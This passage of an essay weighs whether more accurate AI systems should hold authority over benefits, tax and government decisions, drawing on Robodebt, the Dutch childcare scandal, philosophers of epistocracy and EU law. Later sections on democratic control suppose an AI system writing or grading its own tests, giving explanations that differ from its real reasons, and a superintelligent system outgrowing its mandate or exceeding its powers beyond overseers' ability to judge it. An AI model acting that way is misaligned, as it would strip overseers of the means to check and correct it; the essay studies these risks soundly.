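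The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, so the problem was not that nobody could understand it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would not comply with the law. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against individual debts. Instead of appealing, which would have brought the question before a more public forum, the department kept using the method on other people. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

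Robodebt failed on both competence and accountability. Checking a few hundred averaged debts against payslips would have revealed the errors. These affected people with irregular earnings, who are common among benefit claimants. The scheme would have failed the competence rule on that evidence. It would also have failed the rule because it exceeded its legal authority, however accurate it was.

But someone has to apply the rule honestly. The government expected Robodebt to save money, and a department that measured success by money recovered could have rated the scheme as highly competent. The tribunal's rulings on individual cases provided better information but had no consequences for the scheme. A forum with the power to stop the whole scheme in 2017 could have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts.

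### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee investigated and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The government resigned the following month, but the same prime minister led the next government.

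Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the costs, the authority could demand all of it back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The committee blamed the courts as well as officials, ministers and parliament.

The tax authority used an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate. The model scored applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no explanation of why a score was high.

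A test of competence could have caught the faults in the scoring, provided it used random checks. Suppose two groups each have errors in 5% of their applications, but staff check 40% of the applications from one group and 10% from the other. For every 1,000 applications submitted by each group, staff will find 20 errors in the first group and five in the second. A model that learns from those totals will treat the first group as four times as risky, and staff who follow the model will keep checking that group more and finding more errors there.

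The competence rule would have helped less with the repayments. A more accurate decider applying the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined the same families. The competence rule would have given grounds to object only if someone had included proportionate treatment in the goal.

The main failure was therefore one of accountability, and it happened while humans held every post. Parents could go to court, and judges could question the tax authority, but for years the judges sided with it. Both scandals are good evidence that people need forums where they will be heard and that can force a change, but weak evidence that having humans make the decisions provides such forums.

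### How much accuracy accountability is worth

Keeping the benefits staff in charge so that a person answers for each decision would lead to 2,000 more mistakes a year than using the system. But accountability can also reduce mistakes. Suppose claimants can appeal against the staff's decisions but not the system's, and appeals correct half of the staff's 5,000 mistakes. That leaves 2,500, fewer than the system's 3,000, so the staff produce better results despite being less accurate initially.

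This is a reason to allow appeals against the system too. If appeals corrected half of its mistakes, only 1,500 would remain. Appeals might work less well against the system, because an appellant may find it harder to challenge a decision whose reasons nobody knows. But the system would still leave fewer mistakes uncorrected if appeals corrected more than one in six.

According to Bovens, accountability also lets voters control their government, discourages the abuse of power, and makes organisations learn. The office can serve all three purposes without giving up the system's accuracy. A named senior official can answer for the system's error rate and have the power to withdraw the system, an independent tribunal with access to the records can hear appeals, and the office can compensate people without asking who was at fault. These measures cost money, and Bovens warns that excessive scrutiny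 turns agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies".

If an organisation refuses such arrangements, people can reasonably prefer a somewhat less accurate human decider whom they can challenge. Robodebt's victims had no reason to trust the government's view of its own accuracy, and an error rate that outsiders cannot check deserves much less trust than one that a tribunal tests every week.

With the arrangements in place, claimants lose only a person they can blame for making this particular decision. In benefits, keeping such a person seems worth giving up very little accuracy. Someone who didn't yet know whether her claim would be decided wrongly would presumably choose a 3% risk of error with compensation over a 5% risk with a clerk to blame.

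Criminal trials are a harder case, because a conviction also condemns the defendant, and many people think that only someone who can be held accountable for condemning a person should do it. If human judges would convict 30 out of 10,000 innocent defendants and an AI system would convict 20, anyone who would keep the judges because they are accountable would have to be willing to defend the ten extra convictions to the people in prison.

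## The objection from legitimacy

Suppose the benefits office makes its AI system fully accountable, with appeals and compensation. A claimant could welcome this and still object that nobody had the right to put the system in charge of her claim. The system's lower error rate is a good reason to want its decisions, but that may not mean she has to accept them.

Philosophers treat giving authority to the most competent as a question about legitimacy. They developed most of their arguments with whole governments in mind, and some are much weaker against a system that does one job, such as assessing tax.

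### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people reached them.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

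Many democrats deny claim 1 or claim 2. Estlund accepts both, at least for the sake of argument, and says that people can deserve equal respect even if some have better political judgement. He rejects claim 3, and calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows more than her patient about which operation he needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most people have never consented to their government, and an expert who wants to govern them has to answer "what makes you boss?"

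His reason for calling it a fallacy is the requirement of qualified acceptability:

1. Nobody may rule others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
2. A justification based on superior wisdom has to say who the wiser people are.
3. Whoever it names, some qualified point of view will deny that they are wiser.
4. Superior wisdom therefore doesn't entitle anyone to rule.

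The requirement is a compromise between two extremes. If every objection counted, a racist could block universal suffrage by refusing to accept it. If only correct objections counted, a pope who really knew God's will could force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. Estlund thinks the atheists' objection should count even if they are wrong about God. But he gives no complete account of which views qualify, and draws the line where his argument needs it. An epistocrat can draw the line elsewhere and call anyone who rejects a well-designed exam unreasonable.

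Estlund still cares about competence. He points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, which give everyone equal influence because no one has any. People prefer elections partly because they expect voters to do better than a coin. He concludes that democracy makes the best decisions of the arrangements that all qualified points of view could accept. The competence rule could have a similar restriction, choosing the best decider only from those whose authority people could not reasonably reject.

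The restriction would rule out much less in tax assessment than in government as a whole. If parliament has set the tax rules and decided how much each kind of error counts, an independent tester can compare 10,000 assessments with the correct amounts. Someone who accepts the rules and the test has little reason to dispute which assessor is more accurate. No such test could settle the city's choice between a hospital and a tax cut, let alone show who would govern best.

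### Hershovitz's objection to Raz

Raz held that authority is normally legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by obeying it. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, objects that under this test, legitimacy depends only on what an authority tells people to do. That is fine for a guitar teacher, whose students don't mind whether she learned to teach from books or from experience, as long as they improve. But people care how a government decides, and may object to even a good law if ministers agreed it behind closed doors.

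Hershovitz argues that letting people take part in government gives them some control over their own lives, treats them as equals and shares power fairly. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right".

A defender of Raz could say that people also have reasons to respect a fair procedure, so they act better on their reasons by obeying a law made through one. Hershovitz replies that this would make Raz's thesis empty, because it would then be consistent with any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true.

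Raz's thesis also faces a difficulty unrelated to democracy. It may be sensible for someone to follow an adviser even when it would not be right for the adviser to force her to. Brennan agrees, although he defends epistocracy. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says a nutritionist may not compel him to follow a diet, even if she knows it would be good for him.

These objections are strong against a government of experts, but the benefits office is different. One of Hershovitz's examples of a group that can bind its members is a football team deciding which tournament to enter. Once the team has voted, it can leave the travel bookings to whoever is best at them. Likewise, a parliament that has decided who should receive benefits can leave individual claims to the most accurate decider. Claimants have the same say in the rules whether a clerk or a machine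 applies them.

This answer works less well when the rules are vague. If the law requires claimants to take "reasonable steps" to find work, whoever applies the law also has to decide part of what that phrase means. A system that required 20 job applications a week would be making policy that nobody had voted for. A clerk who set the same requirement would also be making policy, but it would affect only the claims she handled.

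Hershovitz accepts that people also want expertise, which is partly why they elect representatives instead of voting on everything themselves. He also accepts that people could stop being obliged to obey a fair procedure if its results were consistently disastrous. He doesn't say how much worse a decision may be before its quality matters more than the fact that people made it together.

### Whether democracy passes the same test

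An epistocrat can reply that democracy also imposes power on people who reasonably object. If 60% of voters approve a tax, the other 40% have to pay it too. Some of them may reasonably doubt that giving everyone a vote is a good way to set taxes. If one reasonable objection is enough to make authority illegitimate, then no government has legitimate authority.

Estlund accepts that majorities rule minorities, but he thinks unequal voting needs a further justification. Under majority rule, people lose particular votes, but a law that gives some people fewer votes than others, or none, places them permanently under the others' rule. Unless someone can justify this additional form of rule to every qualified point of view, people should have equal votes.

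The strength of this answer depends on how much the word "permanently" matters. A religious minority with 10% of the votes could lose on everything it cares about for a century, while someone who failed a voting exam could take it again. Estlund can reply that nobody has declared the minority less wise, but then his complaint is more about ranking citizens than about how much power each one has.

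Estlund's own proposals support this reading. He imagines a city of 200,000 voters where people can buy vouchers to spend on political campaigns. Each voucher costs more than the last, and the profits pay for free vouchers for everyone else. In his example, most people's contribution rises from $5 to $19, and the biggest buyers contribute $255. He can accept this inequality because it doesn't depend on anyone being wiser than anyone else.

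An AI system that assesses everyone's taxes doesn't rank one citizen above another. But the people who build it or set its goals may gain power over everyone else, and they would need to justify that power.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that people don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces epistocratic rule, in a way that escapes the objection from reasonable disagreement. This suggests a defence of the competence rule. Suppose an elected parliament tests an AI system against its tax inspectors and votes to let the system assess tax. The system's authority then comes from the vote, and its test results are parliament's reason for voting that way. This answers a taxpayer who asks what made the system boss, and she can vote for a party that would remove it. The defence is much weaker if parliament hands over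 government as a whole, because a later parliament might lack the power to take it back.

### Biases that come with knowledge

Another objection to epistocracy, the demographic objection, is that the people who pass the test may share interests or prejudices that make their decisions worse. People with more education and money tend to know more about politics, so they would be more likely to pass.

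Suppose people who pass a voting exam are right 70% of the time on most questions, compared with the average voter's 60%, but only 40% of the time on questions where their interests conflict with other people's, compared with 55% for the average voter. If one question in ten is of this kind, those who passed are still right more often overall, 67% of the time compared with 59.5%.

But the result is different when each group decides by majority vote. With 1,001 people voting independently in each group, both majorities would be right on almost all of the ordinary questions. On the other questions, a majority of average voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time, while a majority of those who passed the exam would almost always be wrong. Out of 100 questions, the group that passed the exam would therefore get about 90 right, and the average voters nearly all.

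Epistocrats can turn the same reasoning against democracy. If most people share a misunderstanding about prices or crime, so that each is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 will almost always be wrong. Nobody can say which group would decide better without knowing which biases are present. This reasoning alone therefore gives a country no reason to transfer the setting of interest rates from voters to experts, or from experts to voters.

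Defenders of democracy can answer that the world has long experience of democracies that work reasonably well and very little of epistocracies. That is a good reason not to replace a whole system of government, but a weaker reason to reject a particular reform that changes who decides one kind of question. Some critics also think it is unjust for one social group to have more political power than another, whatever the results, so showing that ordinary voters are biased too doesn't answer them.

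The objection is strongest when a test, such as an exam or a university degree, measures something other than the decisions themselves. The competence rule is based on the record of decisions. If tax inspectors favour people like themselves, their mistakes will fall mainly on everyone else, and a tester can count those mistakes. A tester can't do this for government as a whole, because there is no agreed list of mistakes to count.

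An AI system can learn the biases of the people whose decisions it was trained on, even though it has no social class itself. It may also apply those biases more consistently than they did. If 200 clerks decide claims, their prejudices differ, and a claimant who reapplies may get a fairer clerk. If a single system decides every claim, she will probably face the same bias again.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

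The legal scholar John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to computers. As Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word, an algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit how people can take part in decisions. It doesn't require machines to seize power, and people may still supervise the algorithms. His argument has two premises:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
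2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes this harder.

Relying on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) questioned Estlund's picture of a permanent ruling elite. Following Lippert-Rasmussen, Danaher counts any arrangement that favours a group for its superior knowledge as epistocracy, even if it covers only a few decisions for a short time. On that definition, the competence rule creates a small epistocracy or algocracy in each class of decisions where it transfers authority.

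Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a computer puts each new item on any shelf with space. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it. He fears that public decision-making could become like this as officials add one algorithm to another. If a system looks for tax evaders, he thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. Knowing that it picks likely evaders isn't enough. Three things make this scrutiny difficult: companies and governments keep their methods secret, people often can't explain the results of machine-learning systems, and many algorithms work only in combination with others.

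Danaher doubts that people should simply resist such systems, which can recover tax that pays for public services and may be fairer than officials. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suspects that some people in the majority prefer human officials because they expect human prejudice to favour them. Danaher does not go as far as endorsing this view, since programmers can build prejudice into a system.

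He also considers four ways to keep the systems and preserve people's part in decisions:

- **Human review.** If the reviewers can't understand the system, they can't check it. If only specialists can, the specialists become a new elite.
- **Improving people's minds** with drugs or implants. This might help people to catch up with one another, but not with software that handles billions of pieces of data.
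- **Recording officials** as they record everyone else. This would give citizens more information but no better understanding of it.
- **Personal AI assistants** that explain decisions. Other people would have to build them, and users might follow their advice without understanding it.

He accepts that a combination might work but is pessimistic. The fourth remedy has become much more practical since he wrote, because a taxpayer can now ask a language model to explain her assessment, though she still has to trust the explanation.

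Danaher's argument applies more strongly to choosing whom to audit than to calculating tax. A taxpayer can check her bill without knowing how the software works, because she or an accountant can apply the published rules to her income. The choice of whom to audit is harder to check, because no published rule gives the correct answer and publishing the factors could help evaders. But human tax inspectors also keep their methods secret, and a taxpayer rarely learns why one of them chose her. If this kind of secrecy makes power illegitimate, much of existing government is illegitimate too. Danaher partly accepts this. He regards people's present dependence on experts as a compromise they should escape if they can.

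His objection to specialist reviewers also seems too strong. Judges already depend on experts to explain DNA evidence without giving those experts the power to govern. A tribunal that can only overturn audits has far less power than a body that decides tax policy. His worry is more serious when an AI system runs an entire economy, because there would be no published rule to check its decisions against.

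### Whether machines have a duty to explain

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher's account is too simple. He thinks opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. A minister who won't explain why she cancelled someone's pension, for example, fails in a duty to that person. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, at least not in the same sense. Volkov concludes that the standards people apply to human governments have less force against algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

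For a narrow class of decisions, critics can answer Volkov's argument without a new theory. The benefits office has a duty to give claimants reasons, and it still has that duty when it buys software. If the system is so opaque that the office can't give reasons, the office breaches its duty, whatever duties the system has. Volkov's argument matters more if an AI system governs with no human institution above it, because then perhaps nobody has the duty. Some people would regard that as the strongest objection to such a government. On Volkov's view, it would differ from the objection people make to a secretive minister.

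### A people's own moral record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this kind of rule. His argument clearly works for objections about class bias or about ranking some citizens above others. It is less clear that it works for the objection from reasonable disagreement, since people could reasonably dispute a machine's wisdom, just as they could a philosopher's.

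Donahue objects to every form of epistocracy, including AI rule, for a different reason. He argues that none of them gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country's citizens campaign against slavery for 20 years and then vote to abolish it. If an AI ruler had abolished slavery on its first day, the law would be just as good, but the citizens would not have achieved abolition together.

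In the example, the achievement also comes with 20 more years of slavery than there would have been under the AI. The enslaved people could fairly ask why they should wait for everyone else to improve morally. A defender of Donahue's view could say that a people needs only an adequate opportunity for such achievements, and doesn't have to make every important decision itself. That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open how much harm the opportunity is worth.

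The objection has little force against automated tax assessment. A country might become morally better by deciding for itself how much the rich should pay to support the poor, even if a machine would choose a better rate, but not by having its own officials add up people's income. Donahue's argument is therefore more useful than Danaher's for choosing which decisions to delegate. It gives people a reason to keep the choices that express their values, and it lets them delegate the routine work of carrying those choices out.

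### Acceptance and authorisation

People may accept an AI system's decisions even if it has no right to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse acceptance with the right to decide. Social scientists influenced by Max Weber call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. But that belief can be mistaken, just as the public trusted Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light.

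Stone and Mittelstadt think public opinion is an especially poor guide to whether automated systems are legitimate, because people stop questioning systems they use every day, computers look objective, and companies often keep the details secret. A majority may also approve of a system because the harm falls on other people. If an audit system directed most of its wrongful audits at 20% of taxpayers, the other 80% might be happy with it, but the 20% would still have good reason to complain.

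Conversely, claimants might distrust a system that parliament has authorised and that treats them fairly. The system would still be legitimate, but their distrust could make it work badly, for example if people who qualified for benefits stopped applying. An organisation therefore needs to know whether it has the right to use a system and also what people think of that system.

Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against treating accuracy or expertise as a source of legitimacy, which a simple version of the competence rule would do. They hold that what makes power legitimate depends on the kind of power. Consent could be enough in some cases, but it often fails for automated systems because people don't understand them or can't refuse them. Someone who needs benefits to pay the rent has no real choice about who decides her claim. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic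 authorisation.

An organisation may already have some of the authority it needs. A company that may lawfully hire staff doesn't necessarily need new permission to use software for hiring. But Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation can also give power to someone who never had it. Their example is COMPAS, whose maker gained influence over which defendants go to jail before trial. When a parliament lets its tax authority assess tax, it doesn't also give power to the company that supplies the software. If the company decides how the system interprets an unclear rule, either the company needs its own authorisation or the tax authority has to make that decision itself.

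## The objection from democratic control

A parliament may have the right to put an AI system in charge of assessing tax or benefits, but the public still needs ways to change the system's goals, challenge its decisions and remove it. Some critics of the competence rule doubt that people can keep these powers once the decision-maker knows far more than they do.

### Who controls the test

Before anyone can apply the competence rule, someone has to define the classes of decisions, choose the loss function and certify the results. The rule can't determine who should do this, because finding the most competent tester would require another test, which someone would also have to set. The authority to set the first test therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a vote in parliament.

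Whoever defines the classes can change who gets to decide. In the earlier example, the AI system was better than the staff at simple benefit claims but worse at complex ones. If 90,000 of the office's 100,000 claims are simple and it treats them all as one class, the system decides them all. If complex claims are a class of their own, staff keep those 10,000 and there are 400 fewer mistakes. A minister who wanted to cut staff could choose the first definition without changing any test results.

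A vendor can get a similar advantage by choosing which results to publish. Even if its system is only as accurate as the staff, a fair test will show the system to be significantly better about 2.5% of the time, by chance. If the vendor runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best one, the chance of a misleading result rises to 22%. An AI system could gain the same kind of control if it wrote the test cases, graded the answers or tested its own successor.

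Critics of epistocracy have raised the same problem about exams for voters. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, describes their worry that the politicians in charge of the exams would use them to give more power to their own supporters. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify politically competent people. If Kogelmann is right, nobody can design a test that measures political competence, though a government could easily hold a rigged exam. Benefit claims are different because outsiders can check the answers, but only if they are allowed to see the claims.

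### What independent testing requires

A government needs the skill to evaluate information as well as access to it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give the example of Basel II, a set of international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators lacked the technical skill to check whether the models worked, which became obvious only during the 2008 financial crisis. In their view, a government that can't evaluate a supplier's claims when it buys a system has lost control of that system before it is in use.

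For the benefits office, independent testing would need at least the following:

- Parliament, or a body answerable to it, defines the classes and weights the errors.
- A tester whom neither the vendor nor the ministry can dismiss chooses the claims and keeps them secret until the test.
- The vendor gives the tester the version that the office will use, and every major update to it.
- The tester publishes every result, and claimants' groups can challenge how it marked the answers.

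The tester would also need its own engineers and enough money to run the system many times. A vendor could still influence testers who hoped to work for it later, so parliament might pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

### Delegation to central banks

A defender of the competence rule can reply that democracies already give power to people who know more than voters do. Landa and Pevnick's defence of representative democracy as a kind of epistocracy supports this reply, and central banks are probably the best example. Legislatures let them set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term, even though this leads to higher inflation.

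Rost describes how legislatures keep control of central banks, which publish their minutes, send their leaders to testify before legislators, and have their next leaders chosen by politicians. Few voters know how to set an interest rate, but anyone can see that a bank has failed if inflation is 9% and its target was 2%. A voter who accepts this arrangement has little reason to object to an AI tax assessor with an equally narrow job and an equally visible record.

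The reply works only if the AI system is subject to the same kinds of control. A central bank that chose its own target, measured inflation itself and appointed its own governor would be very hard for a democracy to control, however good its economists were.

### Lessons from administrative law

American law has long dealt with expert agencies that know more than the Congress that created them and the courts that review them. These agencies can drift from their purpose, for example by serving the industry they regulate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to this law for ways to control AI systems that help govern AI. The lessons would also apply to the benefits office.

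Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work. An instruction to apply the eligibility rules for benefits, and to treat a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, would probably meet that standard. If Congress only told an AI system to run the benefits system well, the AI or its developer would be left to make policy.

Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates authority over "major questions" of great significance. By analogy, a law that let the tax authority use modern technology would not authorise an AI system to set tax rates. Caputo suggests that decisions about critical risk thresholds or autonomous AI in the military might need to be reserved for people, or for AI systems under close human instruction.

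Agencies must also give reasons. A court that can't tell whether a decision was right can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than excuses it thought of later. Finally, agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. A farm workers' union could then point out that the benefits system's method misread seasonal wages before the system refused anyone.

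In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to how agencies interpret the laws that define their own powers. An AI system likewise shouldn't decide which cases it has authority over, because it could then expand that authority.

The analogy with agencies is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. A court can question officials and read their emails, but an AI system's explanation may not match what produced its decision. Caputo hopes that studying models' inner workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until those methods are reliable, requiring reasons could reward systems for writing plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

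Model updates also make democratic control difficult. An agency usually needs months to change a rule, and the public can read the old and new versions. A developer can change thousands of future decisions overnight by updating a model, even though the written rules stay the same. To preserve public participation, the law would have to treat an important update as a new rule.

One of Caputo's examples also raises the problem of who controls the test. AI companies set thresholds at which a model needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. Caputo thinks an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, perhaps with an accountable person making the final decision. If that person couldn't tell a good threshold from a bad one, the AI system would in effect decide which models get the evaluation. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of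 the problems of governing AI.

### When overseers can't judge the results

Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligent system had authority over a limited area, such as checking whether countries were keeping a treaty. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job and that human institutions have the legal power to suspend it.

In an ordinary institution, one check can work when another fails. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and later replace them. Rost argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the system has done. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious fault 20% of the time. All three miss it in 0.8% of cases if they fail independently, but in 20% if they always fail together.

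Judging the system by its results may not solve the problem. Suppose a government judges a health service by its waiting times, which fall because discouraged patients have stopped asking for treatment. People can discover this today, but Rost suggests that a superintelligent system might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflected what people cared about. In that case, the overseers would have to ask the system whether their test of it was any good.

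A limited mandate could also grow. According to Rost, legislatures impressed by the system's results might vote to give it one new area after another. The system might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Problems such as trade and security overlap, which would often provide a plausible reason to extend its work. Voters could approve of every step and still end up with an arrangement they would have rejected at the start.

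Rost suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. These checks would help less if the systems made the same mistakes, as current language models often do.

The argument has little force against the benefits system. Rost says the danger begins when overseers can no longer evaluate the decider for themselves, and a system can be much better than any clerk while overseers can still evaluate it. An auditor may need a day to check a claim that the system decides in a second, but the auditor can still find the system's mistakes.

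### Commitments between rich and poor

The public can also lose control to a decision-maker it fully understands. Goldstein's *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* builds on an account of democratisation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which giving everyone the vote lets the poor believe a promise from the rich.

Suppose the poor would gain 10 a year from a tax on the rich, and an average of 6 a year from a revolution, after allowing for the damage. The rich promise to pay the tax, but they have a reason to keep the promise only when a revolution threatens. If that happens one year in five, the promise is worth 2 a year on average, and the poor gain more by revolting. If everyone has the vote, the poor can pass the tax every year, so they get 10 a year and have no reason to revolt.

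Brennan has proposed an "epistocratic veto", under which a council chosen for competence could override laws it judged incompetent. Goldstein argues that the council's preferences would differ systematically from those of the typical voter. In the example, if the council blocked half of the redistribution, the poor would get 5 a year and a revolution would again be worth more to them. If it blocked 30%, they would get 7 and not revolt. Goldstein's formal model shows that the veto narrows the conditions under which democracy prevents a revolution. It is an open question how large this effect is in practice and how it compares with democracy's own commitment problems.

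Goldstein's argument is about a human council, but an AI system with a veto could have the same effect if the people who set its goals wanted lower taxes. An accurate system that pays benefits under a law passed by parliament is much less of a threat. It might even strengthen the commitment, since a government that wanted to save money couldn't quietly tell it to lose applications.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future, including the arrival of transformative AI. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* summarises their view that very capable AI would weaken the argument that democracies make wise decisions, but that democracy would still be useful as a commitment device, a defence that doesn't depend on voters making good decisions. They also think such AI could make autocracy more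 competitive by providing loyal bureaucrats and soldiers. A ruler with both would have less reason to fear a revolution, and so less reason to share power.

### Decisions reserved for people

Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025 that some government decisions belong to a "non-delegable core", which people must keep however good AI systems become. Engin and colleagues develop the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

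1. Some decisions determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.
2. Such a decision is legitimate only if an accountable person takes part in making it. Supervising from a distance or reviewing it later is not enough.
3. An AI system can't be accountable in the required sense.
4. Governments may therefore not delegate these decisions to AI systems, however well the systems would make them.

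The argument doesn't assume that people judge better than machines. Engin and colleagues leave that question open.

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that humans remain in charge if they write the system's rules. They reply that nobody can write adequate rules beforehand for the decisions at issue. The second is that a second AI system could check the original one, but they reply that this adds no one who is responsible. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a good system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that it improves the decisions without making any person answerable for them.

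They also warn that better performance makes the core harder to protect. The more often a system is right, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it, and an official who always defers has in effect delegated the decision.

Some harms come from many small decisions. Removing one post from a social network rarely matters much, but millions of removals can change what a country is able to discuss. For these cases, Engin and colleagues want an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a person in every decision.

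The second premise is the most doubtful. A senior official who chose the benefits system, answers for its error rate and can withdraw it is accountable for what it does. Engin and colleagues need to explain why she must also take part in each decision, especially if that means more people wrongly lose benefits. They themselves say a government fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. They leave the exact boundary in areas such as welfare and immigration for later work.

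The argument for reserving decisions for people is stronger for those that let people correct all the others. If people set the goals, define the classes, appoint the testers and keep the power to withdraw a system, they can recover from wrongly delegating decisions about benefits or tax. If an AI system takes over those powers too, people may be unable to discover or undo the mistake.

### Two European laws

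Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes close to reserving some decisions for people. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, she explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, she can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

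Accuracy isn't one of the exceptions, so the rule doesn't give a system more authority for being more accurate. But a parliament could choose to authorise a system because of its results, which leaves the choice with elected representatives. The word "solely" also creates an obvious way around the rule, since an organisation can have a clerk approve whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

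Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. It doesn't forbid these systems to make decisions, but once it applies, their makers will have to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, override their output and stop them. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a safer system might need less oversight but would always need some. The strictest provision concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

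A legislature could go further and forbid employers to fire anyone on an AI system's decision alone, with no exceptions. The ban would then apply however well the system performed, unless the legislature changed the law. But if a manager could comply by signing a list of names the system had produced, workers would have little more protection than before.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan for agentic government

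In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said that AI models could now carry out a series of actions "without human intervention".

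Officials have since put more emphasis on people. In June, the minister in charge said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. By August, the slogan in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) was "Human leads, AI enables".

The first agents, which the government launched in May, mostly assist staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps verify tax data, one that supports purchasing teams, one that finds information for customer service staff and one that manages IT services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the Cabinet adopted 32 AI advisers in September to assess the likely effects of policies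 and laws and make recommendations. It also approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions.

The 50% target is therefore a poor measure of how much authority the government is transferring. A ministry with 1,000 procedures could meet it by using AI in 500 of them, whether the AI drafts letters or makes the decisions. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, calls the target achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but he thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

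The UAE also chose the share first, whereas the competence rule requires testing a system before deciding how much authority to give it. The April announcement promises a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance, but it assigns follow-up to the taskforce carrying out the plan and names no outside tester.

The government's strategy, which the Cabinet approved in November, aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. If staff are already right 95% of the time, their accuracy can't rise by 90%. The target could mean cutting mistakes by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%, which would be an excellent result. To check whether the government had achieved this, an outsider would need to know which mistakes it counted and how many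 there were before.

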